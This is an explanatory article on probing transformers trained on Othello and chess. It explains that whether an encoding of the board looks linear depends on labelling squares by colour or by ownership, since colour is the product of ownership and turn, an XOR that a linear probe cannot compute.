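# How the choice of target variables makes world-state encodings look linear or nonlinear

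## World states, probes and two ways to label an Othello board

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal activity. They pick a variable, such as the part of speech of a word or the piece on a square of a game board, and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict it from the numbers the network computes internally. They usually call the encoding linear if a weighted sum of those numbers is enough to predict the variable, and nonlinear if only a more flexible probe succeeds. Which label applies can depend on how the researcher defined the variable as well as on the network. The best-known example comes from a network that learned to continue games of Othello.

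Probes became popular in language research between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers were asking whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's layers. Board games offer a cleaner test because a short program can compute the world state exactly after every move. The world state is the set of facts about the environment behind a sequence. For a game record, it is which disc lies on which square.

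### Othello and Othello-GPT

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A legal move must enclose at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then flips every enclosed disc, in all directions, to their own colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

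Once a square has a disc on it, it never becomes empty again, but the disc can change colour many times. A move several squares away can change it. For this reason, Nanda judges in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that an Othello board is harder to work out from a list of moves than a chessboard.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on such lists and named it Othello-GPT (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with 8 layers and a vector of 512 numbers for each position in the sequence. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later paper on the same network, reports that it has 25.3 million parameters. The training set contained 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square outside the centre four.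 The network learned to predict the next token from the ones before it.

No board ever appeared in the input. The tokens carry no disc colours, no record of which discs changed sides and no geometry: C4 lies directly below B4, but their tokens began training as unrelated random vectors. Nor did the training reward good play. Random games have no strategy in them, so the only thing to learn was which moves the rules allow. (Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, but later work has mostly used the synthetic one.)

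On games held back from training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues built a second training set that left out every game opening with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the retrained network's error rate was still only 0.02%, which rote recall of transcripts cannot explain. The network could still have been using shortcuts without computing anything like a board, so Li and colleagues used probes to test this.

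### Activations and probes

Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer and position in the sequence, and together they form a vector. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and probes usually take that total as input. The vector at the twentieth move depends only on the first twenty moves, so a researcher can pair it with the true board after move twenty. The researcher then trains a probe on thousands of such pairs while keeping the network's own weights frozen.

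The target variable is what the probe has to predict, exactly as the researcher labels it. For Othello, it is normally the state of one square, which has three possible values, and each square gets its own probe.

A linear probe computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the vector of 512 activations and W holds three rows of 512 weights, one row for each possible value of the square. Each row multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. The softmax function exponentiates the three scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. It never changes their order, so the probe's answer is simply the value with the highest score. Many probes also add a constant to each score. In geometric terms, a linear probe can only divide activation space with flat boundaries. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation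 Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, count 192 rows for the whole board, three for each of 64 squares, or 98,304 weights in all.

A nonlinear probe has at least one step that is not a weighted sum. Li and colleagues used a two-layer network,

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

Here W₂ forms a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. The ReLU lets the probe respond to combinations of conditions, such as one holding while another fails, so its decision boundaries can be curved or broken.

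A nonlinear probe is flexible enough that it may compute something the network never computed. Nanda describes the extreme case, in which a very powerful probe extracts only the list of moves from the activations and then computes the board from those moves. A linear probe can do much less computation of its own, which is one reason researchers treat its successes as more informative.

For targets with a few possible values, the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases in which the probe's top answer is correct. Some papers instead report the error rate, which is one minus the accuracy. Both figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Over a full game of 60 moves, the number of empty squares falls steadily from 60 to none, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right almost half the time without using the activations. The moves fully determine the board, so *How High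 Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on baselines for probing, sets the highest attainable accuracy at exactly 1.

Numerical targets, such as a position or a speed, call for a different score, R². If y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average of the true values, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that on new data gets a negative score.

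### One position, labelled twice

Li and colleagues used absolute labels, which mark each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty. Relative labels mark each square as mine, theirs or empty, from the point of view of the player to move. Some papers write "yours" or "opponent" instead of "theirs", and some call the scheme egocentric.

The opening moves of a game show how the two labelings differ. In the notation of Li and colleagues, letters mark the rows from top to bottom and digits mark the columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at C5, which encloses the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies at E6, which encloses the black disc on E5 and turns it white.

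| Square | Start, Black to move | After Black plays C5, White to move | After White plays E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black / mine | black / theirs | black / mine |
| E4 | white / theirs | white / mine | white / theirs |
| D5 | white / theirs | black / theirs | black / mine |
| E5 | black / mine | black / theirs | white / theirs |
| C5 | empty / empty | black / theirs | black / mine |
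| E6 | empty / empty | empty / empty | white / theirs |

The discs on D4 and E4 keep their colours through these two moves, but their relative labels change each time because the player to move changes. Black's move flips the disc on D5 from white to black, so it remains "theirs". Throughout the game, each move changes the relative label of every disc already on the board except those it flips. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, so its colour stays fixed while its relative label alternates every turn.

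Relative labels make more sense for predicting legal moves than for recording the board, since most of them change when almost nothing on the board has. Nanda points out that if one swaps the colour of every disc, the legal moves for Black become the legal moves for White. A network that has to continue the game for both sides can therefore apply one rule to "mine" and "theirs", whereas it would need two rules for black and white.

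Both schemes label empty squares the same way, and these squares are also easy to identify. Whether a square has a disc on it depends only on whether its token has appeared, which Li and colleagues note is a linear function of the input moves. The disc's colour depends on everything that has since happened along the lines through that square.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, assigned relative labels by counting timesteps, with black as "mine" on odd steps and white as "mine" on even ones. These labels match the player to move as long as nobody has had to pass.

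### Two meanings of "linear"

Researchers use "linear encoding" for two different properties, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a formula for each. Here z₁, …, zₘ are the values of m features of an input, and f is the activation vector.

The features are linearly accessible if the value zᵢ of each one can be read out of the activations f, to within a small error, as a weighted sum ⟨bᵢ, f⟩ with fixed weights bᵢ.

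The activations linearly represent the features if the whole activation vector f equals z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is a fixed vector for that feature.

Activations can be a weighted sum of features without a linear probe being able to read each feature, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, each worth 0 or 1, and a single activation f = z₁ + 2z₂. The four possible values of f (0, 1, 2 and 3) identify every combination of the features, so no information is missing. But z₁ is 0 when f is 0 or 2, and it is 1 when f is 1 or 3, so no single cut-off on f separates the zeros from the ones. Now suppose the network instead has two activations, z₁ and the product z₁z₂. A probe can read z₁ directly from the first activation, but the pair is not a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂.

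Garg and colleagues prove that the gap between linear and nonlinear readers persists at scale. If at most k of the m features are active at once, a nonlinear reader can recover them all from a number of neurons roughly proportional to k, while a linear reader needs a number roughly proportional to k².

A linear probe tests only accessibility, meaning whether some weighted sum of the activations yields the target. A high score does not show how the activations are built up or whether the rest of the network uses that sum. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists the possibility of steering a network's output along a direction as another property called "linear". Testing for it requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations during a run. The vocabulary is still unsettled. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*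 (2024), Chris Olah defines a linear representation by how features add and scale, and mentions linear readability only as a criterion that might be worth including later.

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions in activation space. Its strong form covers all features, and its weak form covers only some.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They propose stating each claim for one model, one layer, one dataset and one exactly specified feature, with an explicit error tolerance. By that standard, "Othello-GPT encodes the board linearly" can't be tested until someone specifies how to label the squares.

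### Opposite verdicts

Li and colleagues trained their probes on absolute labels. The linear probes did poorly and the two-layer probes did well, so the team concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Their interventions strengthened this conclusion. When they changed the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, the network's predicted moves also changed.

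Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same trained weights and the same formula for a linear probe, but with relative labels. This time the probe recovered the board almost perfectly, and they concluded that the network encodes it linearly.

Both groups' measurements were correct. The two sets of labels describe the same discs, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other square by square. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. It is puzzling that such a simple translation could determine whether a weighted sum can recover the labels.

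## Why a change of variables can defeat a linear probe

Converting "mine" to "black" requires one multiplication, and a linear probe cannot multiply one activation by another because it only computes a weighted sum of activations. This explains most of the Othello-GPT probing results, including why the two-layer probes succeeded. The same algebra gives the conditions under which both labelings would have looked linear.

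### The targets a weighted sum can reach

For a numerical target, a linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights, and b is a constant. The functions of the input that such probes can compute form a vector space, because rescaling one or adding two gives another of the same form. For example, the sum of w·h + b and v·h + a is (w + v)·h + (b + a). For Othello-GPT's 512 activations, the space has at most 513 dimensions.

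If a linear probe can read a target, another can read any affine change of it, meaning a rescaling and a shift. For example, if a probe can read a temperature in Celsius, another can read it in Fahrenheit. Linear probes can also read weighted sums of readable targets. If probes can read who owns each board square, with +1 for mine and −1 for theirs, then adding up their 64 weight vectors gives a probe for how many discs the player to move is ahead. There is no such guarantee for the square or absolute value of a readable target, or for the product of two. A linear probe can read one of these only if some weighted sum of the activations happens to match it.

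*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give identical outputs, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map, given some standard technical conditions. A family of probes should therefore contain the same functions after any such map is applied to the activations. Otherwise, its results would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The only finite-dimensional spaces of continuous functions with this property are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations. Relabelling an Othello square by colour instead of ownership can raise the target's degree from 1 to 2.

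### Colour as a product

For a single square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is theirs and 0 if the square is empty. Let p be the turn variable, +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If c is the colour, with +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, then

c = p·m.

Since p² = 1, m = p·c is equally true, so the algebra gives no reason to treat ownership as more basic than colour. If the network had stored colour and turn, the linear probes would have worked on absolute labels and done poorly on relative ones.

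Suppose instead that the activations contain m and p along separate directions, and no other information about colour. There are then four possible cases for an occupied square.

| Player to move | p | Relative label | m | c = p·m | Absolute label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | +1 | theirs | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | mine | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | theirs | −1 | +1 | black |

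The disc is white when either Black is to move or the disc is mine, but not both. This function is exclusive-or (XOR), the textbook example of a function that a linear classifier cannot learn. A linear classifier would need a score w₁m + w₂p + b that is positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones. The scores for the black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), sum to 2b, and so do the scores for the white cases. No such score exists, because 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

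Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if Black is to move and 0 otherwise. A linear threshold on m and p can classify three of the four cases correctly. For example, the rule "black if m + p is greater than 1" is wrong only when White is to move and the disc belongs to the opponent. Of the 16 ways to assign two labels to four cases, XOR and its negation are the only two that no linear threshold gets fully right.

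Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, does not even get three out of four right when the cases are equally common, because the two black cases average to m = 0 and p = 0, and so do the two white ones. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess under any convex loss if every class has the same average activation. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average activation. If those averages coincide, the probe can do no better than if every example had identical activations, in which case it could only make a constant guess. The paper also proves the converse, and shows that equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between every activation and the label.

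A weighted sum can still be useful when the averages are equal, as the three-out-of-four rule shows, but training does not find such a rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a probe fitted to the optimum with logistic loss gives every training example the same score. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, is then exactly 0.5.

Real games are only roughly balanced, and the covariances show what is left over. Writing E for the average over positions,

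Cov(c, m) = E[p·m²] − E[c]·E[m].

Here m² is 1 on an occupied square and 0 on an empty one. If each player is to move half the time, and whose turn it is has no bearing on whether the square is occupied, the first term equals E[p]·E[m²], which is zero. The second vanishes as well if the square is black as often as it is white. So ownership carries no linear information about colour. The turn variable does carry a little:

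Cov(c, p) = E[p²·m] − E[c]·E[p] = E[m].

In Othello this is not quite zero, because every move adds a disc for the mover and flips at least one more, which improves the mover's lead by at least three. If the player to move leads by D discs, the opponent's lead on the next turn is at most −(D + 3), so the two leads average −1.5 or less. Summed over the board, m therefore averages below zero, and a linear colour probe can do slightly better by guessing that a disc belongs to whoever moved last.

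We can use these figures to estimate how badly a linear colour probe should do. A probe that identified every empty square (nearly half the total) but guessed the colour of every disc would score a little under three-quarters. That is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues list for the best layers.

### Two ReLU units are enough

A two-layer probe can recover the colour exactly with two hidden units:

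c = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1.

The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of m + p. The six combinations of turn and square give five values of m + p.

| m + p | Situation | ReLU(m + p) | ReLU(−m − p) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Black to move, mine | 2 | 0 | +1, black |
| +1 | Black to move, empty | 1 | 0 | 0, empty |
| 0 | Black to move, theirs; or White to move, mine | 0 | 0 | −1, white |
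| −1 | White to move, empty | 0 | 1 | 0, empty |
| −2 | White to move, theirs | 0 | 2 | +1, black |

Black lies at both ends of this line and white in the middle. A linear score can only rise or fall steadily along the line. The two ReLU units fold it at zero, so the ends coincide.

The probe can tolerate any error below 1/4 in each of m and p, because rounding the absolute value of m + p to the nearest whole number still gives the right answer. But it needs more than separable classes. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish features that a flat boundary can separate from features that a weighted sum can reproduce to within a small error. They prove that two features can each be separable while their logical AND remains inseparable even after another ReLU layer, because the gap between the classes can be arbitrarily small.

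Nanda speculated that the original nonlinear probe had learned to do something like this, extracting two linear features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and taking their XOR. The construction above shows only that this would have been easy for the probe to do. A direct test would be to check whether the trained probe's hidden units combine the turn direction with the ownership direction.

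Nanda recounts an independent discussion, held before the answer was known, in which Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

A probe could also get the product without ReLU units by multiplying two linear readings, (w·h + b)(v·h + a). For 512 activations, this needs 1,026 parameters, while a general degree-2 polynomial has 131,841 coefficients. Lee and Kondor tested degree-2 probes built around a single product of this kind on a task about agreement between tokens in Pythia, a family of open language models. These probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC across model sizes, so products of linear readings matter outside board games too.

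### One player's turns at a time

A linear probe has trouble with colour only because the data mixes the two players' turns. On Black's turns p = +1, so c = m, and any probe that reads ownership also reads colour. On White's turns c = −m, so the same probe reads colour if we flip the sign of every weight and the constant.

A researcher can test this without knowing the right labels in advance. A linear colour probe trained only on Black's turns should succeed on those turns, as should one trained only on White's turns on its own, and the two probes' weights should point in opposite directions. When tested on White's turns, the probe trained on Black's should call nearly every black disc white and nearly every white disc black. That is far worse than guessing, but swapping the two answers would fix it. Nanda found that probes trained on one player's turns were nearly perfectly accurate and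 that, to a reasonable degree, they transferred to the other player's turns after a flip.

A single probe trained on all turns must use the same weights for turns that call for w and turns that call for −w. If there are equally many of each, the best-fitting weights are zero. This is why Nanda calls colour a "pathological example" for linear probes.

### When the network stores the product as well

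This assumes that the activations contain m and p but not p·m. If the network also encodes the product along a separate direction, a linear probe can read it, and both labelings look linear. In three dimensions (m, p and p·m), the four occupied cases sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any of the corners from the rest. Encoding these products for a whole Othello board would take up to 64 extra directions, one per square.

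Rohin Shah suggested that language models often store such products without having a use for them. Sam Marks thought this unlikely and ran an experiment to refute it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, used short statements about which country a city is in, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains "not" are both easy to read from the activations. The XOR of these two features has no obvious use, yet linear probes on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B classified it almost perfectly on held-out statements, and Marks concluded that Shah was right.

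As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect the individual words but did no better than 75% on the XOR, the score for getting three of the four cases right. So the effect depends on what the network has learned.

Replies to the post suggest that the effect is less universal. One commenter tested "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model, and the probes scored above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. Another reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% on the XOR only in the last layer and at one point in training. A score of 75% is hard to interpret because a linear probe can reach it using only the two features, but logistic regression should not converge to that solution if the four cases are perfectly balanced. The score could therefore reflect either a slight imbalance or a weak encoding of the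 product.

The products could be there for several reasons. One commenter suggested interference, in which the network computes one feature slightly differently depending on whether another is present. Let a and b be features worth +1 or −1. If the network writes a along the direction v + d when b is +1, and along v − d when b is −1, the activations contain a·v + ab·d. The product ab then has its own direction, d, even though the network had no use for it. Shah thought both accidents of this kind and usefulness played a part. For example, a model might need an XOR with "contains not" to work out the effect of a negation.

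*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* offers a theoretical explanation, which starts from logical AND. With features worth 0 or 1, a single ReLU unit computes it, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and then

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

If a layer makes every pairwise AND readable, it makes every pairwise XOR readable too. Hänni and colleagues prove that one ReLU layer can do this with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, and that a wide enough layer with random weights does so too. Marks's shuffled network showed no such effect, so random weights alone probably don't explain the result in LLaMA. The proofs also assume that only a few features are active at once. This assumption fits Othello poorly, because the turn variable is never zero and most squares eventually hold a disc.

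Stored products would cause a further problem, which Marks raised. If b never varies in the training data, a probe for a can't separate a from ab, and may learn a mixture that fails once b changes. In Othello, m and p·m are identical on Black's turns, so a colour probe trained only on those turns could learn any mixture αm + βp·m with α + β = 1. On White's turns m = −c, so the probe's output is (β − α)c. If the network stores only ownership, β is 0 and the probe's answers are exactly reversed. If it stores only colour, they are correct. If it stores both equally strongly, the output is zero and carries no information about colour. The reversal that Nanda observed and the poor scores of linear colour probes trained on all turns therefore both suggest that Othello-GPT stores ownership much more strongly than colour.

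Probes on language models often carry over to new data better than Marks's argument would suggest. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a possible reason, based on a small network trained to compute ANDs. Linear probes can read the XOR of two inputs from this network, but their largest weight is about 13.3, compared with 4 for reading one input. Most training methods penalize large weights, which pushes a probe towards the simpler feature.

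The product clearly has a meaning in the case of truth and negation. A sentence's truth is the truth of its underlying claim (+1 or −1) multiplied by −1 if the sentence negates the claim and +1 if it doesn't. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) wrote four sentences per city, affirming or denying that it lies in the right or a wrong country. They looked for the directions in Llama-2 along which the four versions contrast most strongly. The top three directions were orthogonal and separated the sentences by their truth, by the truth of the underlying claim, and by whether they contained a negation. A researcher probing this model would call the encoding linear whether they labeled sentences by their own truth or by that of the underlying claim.

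*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same four kinds of sentence in a design that makes the algebra easy to see. The average activation for true affirmative sentences minus the average for false ones gives one difference, and the same calculation for negated sentences gives another. Adding the two differences leaves the part that tracks truth regardless of negation, and subtracting one from the other leaves the part that reverses with negation. In Othello, the corresponding differences are the average activation when a square is black minus the average when it is white, calculated separately for Black's turns and White's turns. If the network stores ownership alone, these differences are equal and opposite, so their sum is zero.

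### Distance and squared distance

Numerical targets raise the same issue, but usually in a milder form. One example is distance and squared distance, which Nanda and colleagues also use in a thought experiment about gravity. Suppose the activations contain a distance r along one direction, and r is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best linear prediction of r² is r − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94. If r is instead spread evenly between 1 and 2, r² is closer to linear in r, and the best R² rises to 0.99. A researcher might attribute such small shortfalls to noise, even though the network encodes r perfectly.

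A line fits r² well only over a range where r² keeps rising at a similar rate. If x is a signed displacement spread evenly between −1 and 1, x² falls and then rises, so its covariance with x is zero and the best linear probe for x² has an R² of 0. As with colour, the linear probe fails even though the activations fully determine the target.

Squaring a distance makes no difference when the target is a yes-or-no question with a single cut-off. "Is r greater than 0.5?" and "Is r² greater than 0.25?" have the same answer for every example, so a probe can compare r with 0.5 if the network stores r, or r² with 0.25 if it stores r². The same is true of any monotone change, meaning one that preserves order, because a threshold depends only on order. Regression also depends on the spacing between values, which squaring changes.

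This protection requires the network to store r, or some monotone function of it, along a direction. If the activations contain only the coordinates x and y, the points within a given distance of the origin form a disc, and no flat boundary can separate that disc from the points around it.

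## Board-game networks probed with both kinds of label

If Othello-GPT stores ownership and turn but not their product, a linear probe should get about three-quarters of squares right with absolute labels and nearly all with relative ones. Researchers tested this on two Othello networks by changing the labels while keeping the network and the form of the probe fixed, and the results closely match the prediction. The evidence for chess is weaker because the best-known comparison changed the data as well as the labels.

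### Absolute labels alone

Li and colleagues trained linear probes and two-layer nonlinear probes on absolute labels after each of Othello-GPT's eight layers. The linear probes' error rate was lowest after the third layer, at 20.4%, and rose to 23.1% by the last. The nonlinear probes got 11.3% of squares wrong after the first layer but only 1.7% after the seventh. For the network trained on championship games, the lowest error rates were 23.6% for linear probes and 9.4% for nonlinear probes.

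The team concluded from this gap that the network represents the board nonlinearly. The inference is sound for colour, but they tried no other description of the discs.

Between the first layer and the seventh, the nonlinear probes' error rate fell by 85%, while the linear probes' error rate hardly changed. The board could therefore be decoded much more accurately from the later activations, but not with a linear probe for colour.

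### The same activations with new labels

Nanda and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer on relative labels. They had 3.5 million training games, though the probes usually converged after about 100,000 samples. They stopped training once the loss on 512 validation games no longer improved, then tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The best layer's probe scored 99.6%. On absolute labels, the best linear probe scored 75.0% and the best two-layer probe 98.7%.

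Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the linear comparison on an eight-layer network of their own, trained on random games. Their scores were within about a percentage point of Nanda and colleagues' at every layer, so the effect does not depend on one set of trained weights.

The table gives the accuracy (%) after each layer, with the error rates of Li and colleagues converted to accuracies.

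| Layer | Linear, absolute: Li and colleagues | Linear, absolute: Nanda and colleagues | Linear, absolute: Hazineh and colleagues | Nonlinear, absolute: Li and colleagues | Nonlinear, absolute: Nanda and colleagues | Linear, relative: Nanda and colleagues | Linear, relative: Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
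| 3 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | – | 74.9 | 95.4 | – | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The relative scores of Nanda and colleagues appear here one layer later than in their own table, which lists 90.9% under the activations that enter the first layer. That placement is almost certainly a mistake. For those activations, they report only 76.8% accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones, and a probe that gets 90.9% of three-way labels right must do at least that well on this simpler question. Hazineh and colleagues also found 90.8% after the first layer. The shift doesn't change the best scores, but each column of the original table pairs relative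 scores with absolute scores from one layer earlier.

Accuracy over all squares makes the linear colour probes look better than they are, because empty squares are easy to identify. Nanda and colleagues could do so with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. Averaged over a game, about 53% of squares hold a disc. If all the errors fall on those squares, their best linear colour probe gets 47% of discs wrong, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. On the same assumption, the best two-layer colour probe gets about 2.5% wrong, and the best linear ownership probe less than 1%.

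This also explains why the linear colour scores are flat across layers. After the first layer, the probe can already identify the empty squares, and later layers add almost no colour information that a weighted sum can use. But ownership accuracy keeps rising until the sixth or seventh layer. A researcher who saw only the linear colour scores might conclude that the last seven layers contribute nothing to tracking the board.

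At every layer where both scores exist, the linear ownership probe also beats the two-layer colour probe. The colour probe is more flexible, but it has to learn a product for each square, while the ownership labels already account for the turn.

### Why the linear baselines differ

With absolute labels, Li and colleagues' best linear probe scored 79.6%, while Nanda and colleagues' best scored only 75.0% on the same network. Under the same assumption about empty squares, the probes misclassified 39% and 47% of discs, respectively.

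Li and colleagues randomly assigned individual pairs of activations and square states to training and validation, so positions from the same game could appear in both sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games. Overlap can inflate scores, but it should help a nonlinear probe at least as much as a linear one, and the two papers' nonlinear scores differ by only about a point. The different splits therefore probably explain little of the gap. Linear probes on untrained networks scored about 72% and 35% in the two papers, so something else in the set-ups must have differed too.

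The cause remains unclear, but it makes little difference to the main comparison, because even the higher baseline is 11 points below the worst relative score in the table.

### Turns, passes and smaller networks

Nanda and colleagues assigned relative labels by counting moves, so after a pass every disc's label is wrong until the next pass. *From States to Dynamics* avoids this problem by replaying each game to find the player to move. Its linear probes on Othello-GPT score between 99.4% and 99.5% after each of the last three layers. These scores are almost the same as the earlier figures, so passes can't matter much on average. They could still contribute to the drop in accuracy that Nanda and colleagues saw near the end of games, when passes are most common.

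Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also allowed for passes when converting every board to the view of the player to move. Linear probes on a new network trained on 5 million random games scored above 97% after each of the last four layers. Linear probes trained to predict which colour would move next scored above 99%. The latter result supports the XOR explanation's assumption that the turn variable, like ownership, lies along a direction in the activations.

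Hazineh and colleagues then trained smaller networks, down to a single layer with one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence). Even the smallest network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. After the first layer, linear probes on relative labels scored 90.8% in the eight-layer network and about the same in the one-layer and four-layer networks. In the eight-layer network, accuracy rose with depth and levelled off after the sixth layer.

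The team probed the smaller networks with relative labels only, so these results don't show that absolute labels would have failed in them. But in the eight-layer network the two labelings were already 15 points apart after one layer, which suggests that the effect doesn't require a deep network.

The attention heads provide some evidence that does not rely on probes. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both found heads that attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's. When the turn changes, these heads switch from one colour's moves to the other's. A head that tracked colour would keep attending to Black's moves, for example, whoever's turn it was. Hazineh and colleagues found that these two kinds make up more than 99% of the heads in the third and fourth layers. This is what one would expect if the network worked out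 ownership directly, though it doesn't prove what the heads write into the activations.

### The chess comparison

The Othello network trained on human games had given poor results, and Karvonen suspected that it had seen too few games. Chess offered far more data, so Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in chess transcripts. The linear probes sorted each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either side.

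A probe that Karvonen trained on white and black labels at every move scored 86%. The probes for "my piece" and "their piece" scored between 98.0% and 99.2%, depending on the network. Karvonen concluded that the chess network also stores the board from the point of view of the player to move.

However, Karvonen obtained the relative labels by training on only one player's turns at a time. Within one player's turns, the two labelings differ only in name, so a probe trained on White's turns is both a colour probe and an ownership probe. The 86% and 99% results therefore differ in which positions the probe had to cover.

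The difference still suggests that a probe needs different weights to read a piece's colour on White's turns than on Black's. If the network stores ownership, the two sets of weights should be opposites. But the scores would look the same if the network stored colour along one direction on White's turns and along an unrelated direction on Black's. In that case, a single probe trained on relative labels across all turns could fail too. One can rule this out by relabelling every position and training one probe on all of them, as Baldwin did for Othello, or by training on one player's turns and testing on the other's.

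Karvonen's follow-up paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), also gives no score for absolute labels. It reports probe accuracies of 99.6% for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one on 10,000 held-out games, again with separate probes for White's and Black's moves.

The drop to 86% is also smaller than in Othello, and there are two reasons to expect this. First, at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, so a probe that recognized every piece but guessed its colour at random would score at least 75%. Second, pieces never change colour in chess and many stay near their own side of the board, so a probe for a square on White's back rank will often be right if it guesses white.

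Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) kept absolute labels in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million chess games and probed it for the type and colour of the piece on each square. Their linear probes read the board reliably, and did best after the seventh and eighth layers. The weights for a white knight, for example, were close to the sum of the weights for "white" and "knight" from two separate probes.

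This network may store colour as well as ownership or instead of it, in which case absolute labels would work. Alternatively, empty squares and typical piece locations may account for much of the score. Probing the same activations with relative labels would help decide between these explanations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also uses absolute labels for its linear board probes, while noting that others label pieces by whose turn it is. It is still unclear which labelling suits linear probes better for chess, and the answer may differ between networks.

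### Relative labels become the starting point

Relative labels soon became the default in Othello research. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trains separate probes for "own", "enemy" and "empty" squares and does not test colour labels again. Lee and colleagues use tensor product probes to look for structure shared between squares, starting from labels for the current player and the opponent. *From States to Dynamics* also labels the board relative to the current player in its work on detecting illegal moves.

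Individual neurons seem easier to describe in these terms too. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron's activity. The trees could split on whether each square was mine, yours or empty, which square the last move filled and which discs it flipped. Trees at most four splits deep explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

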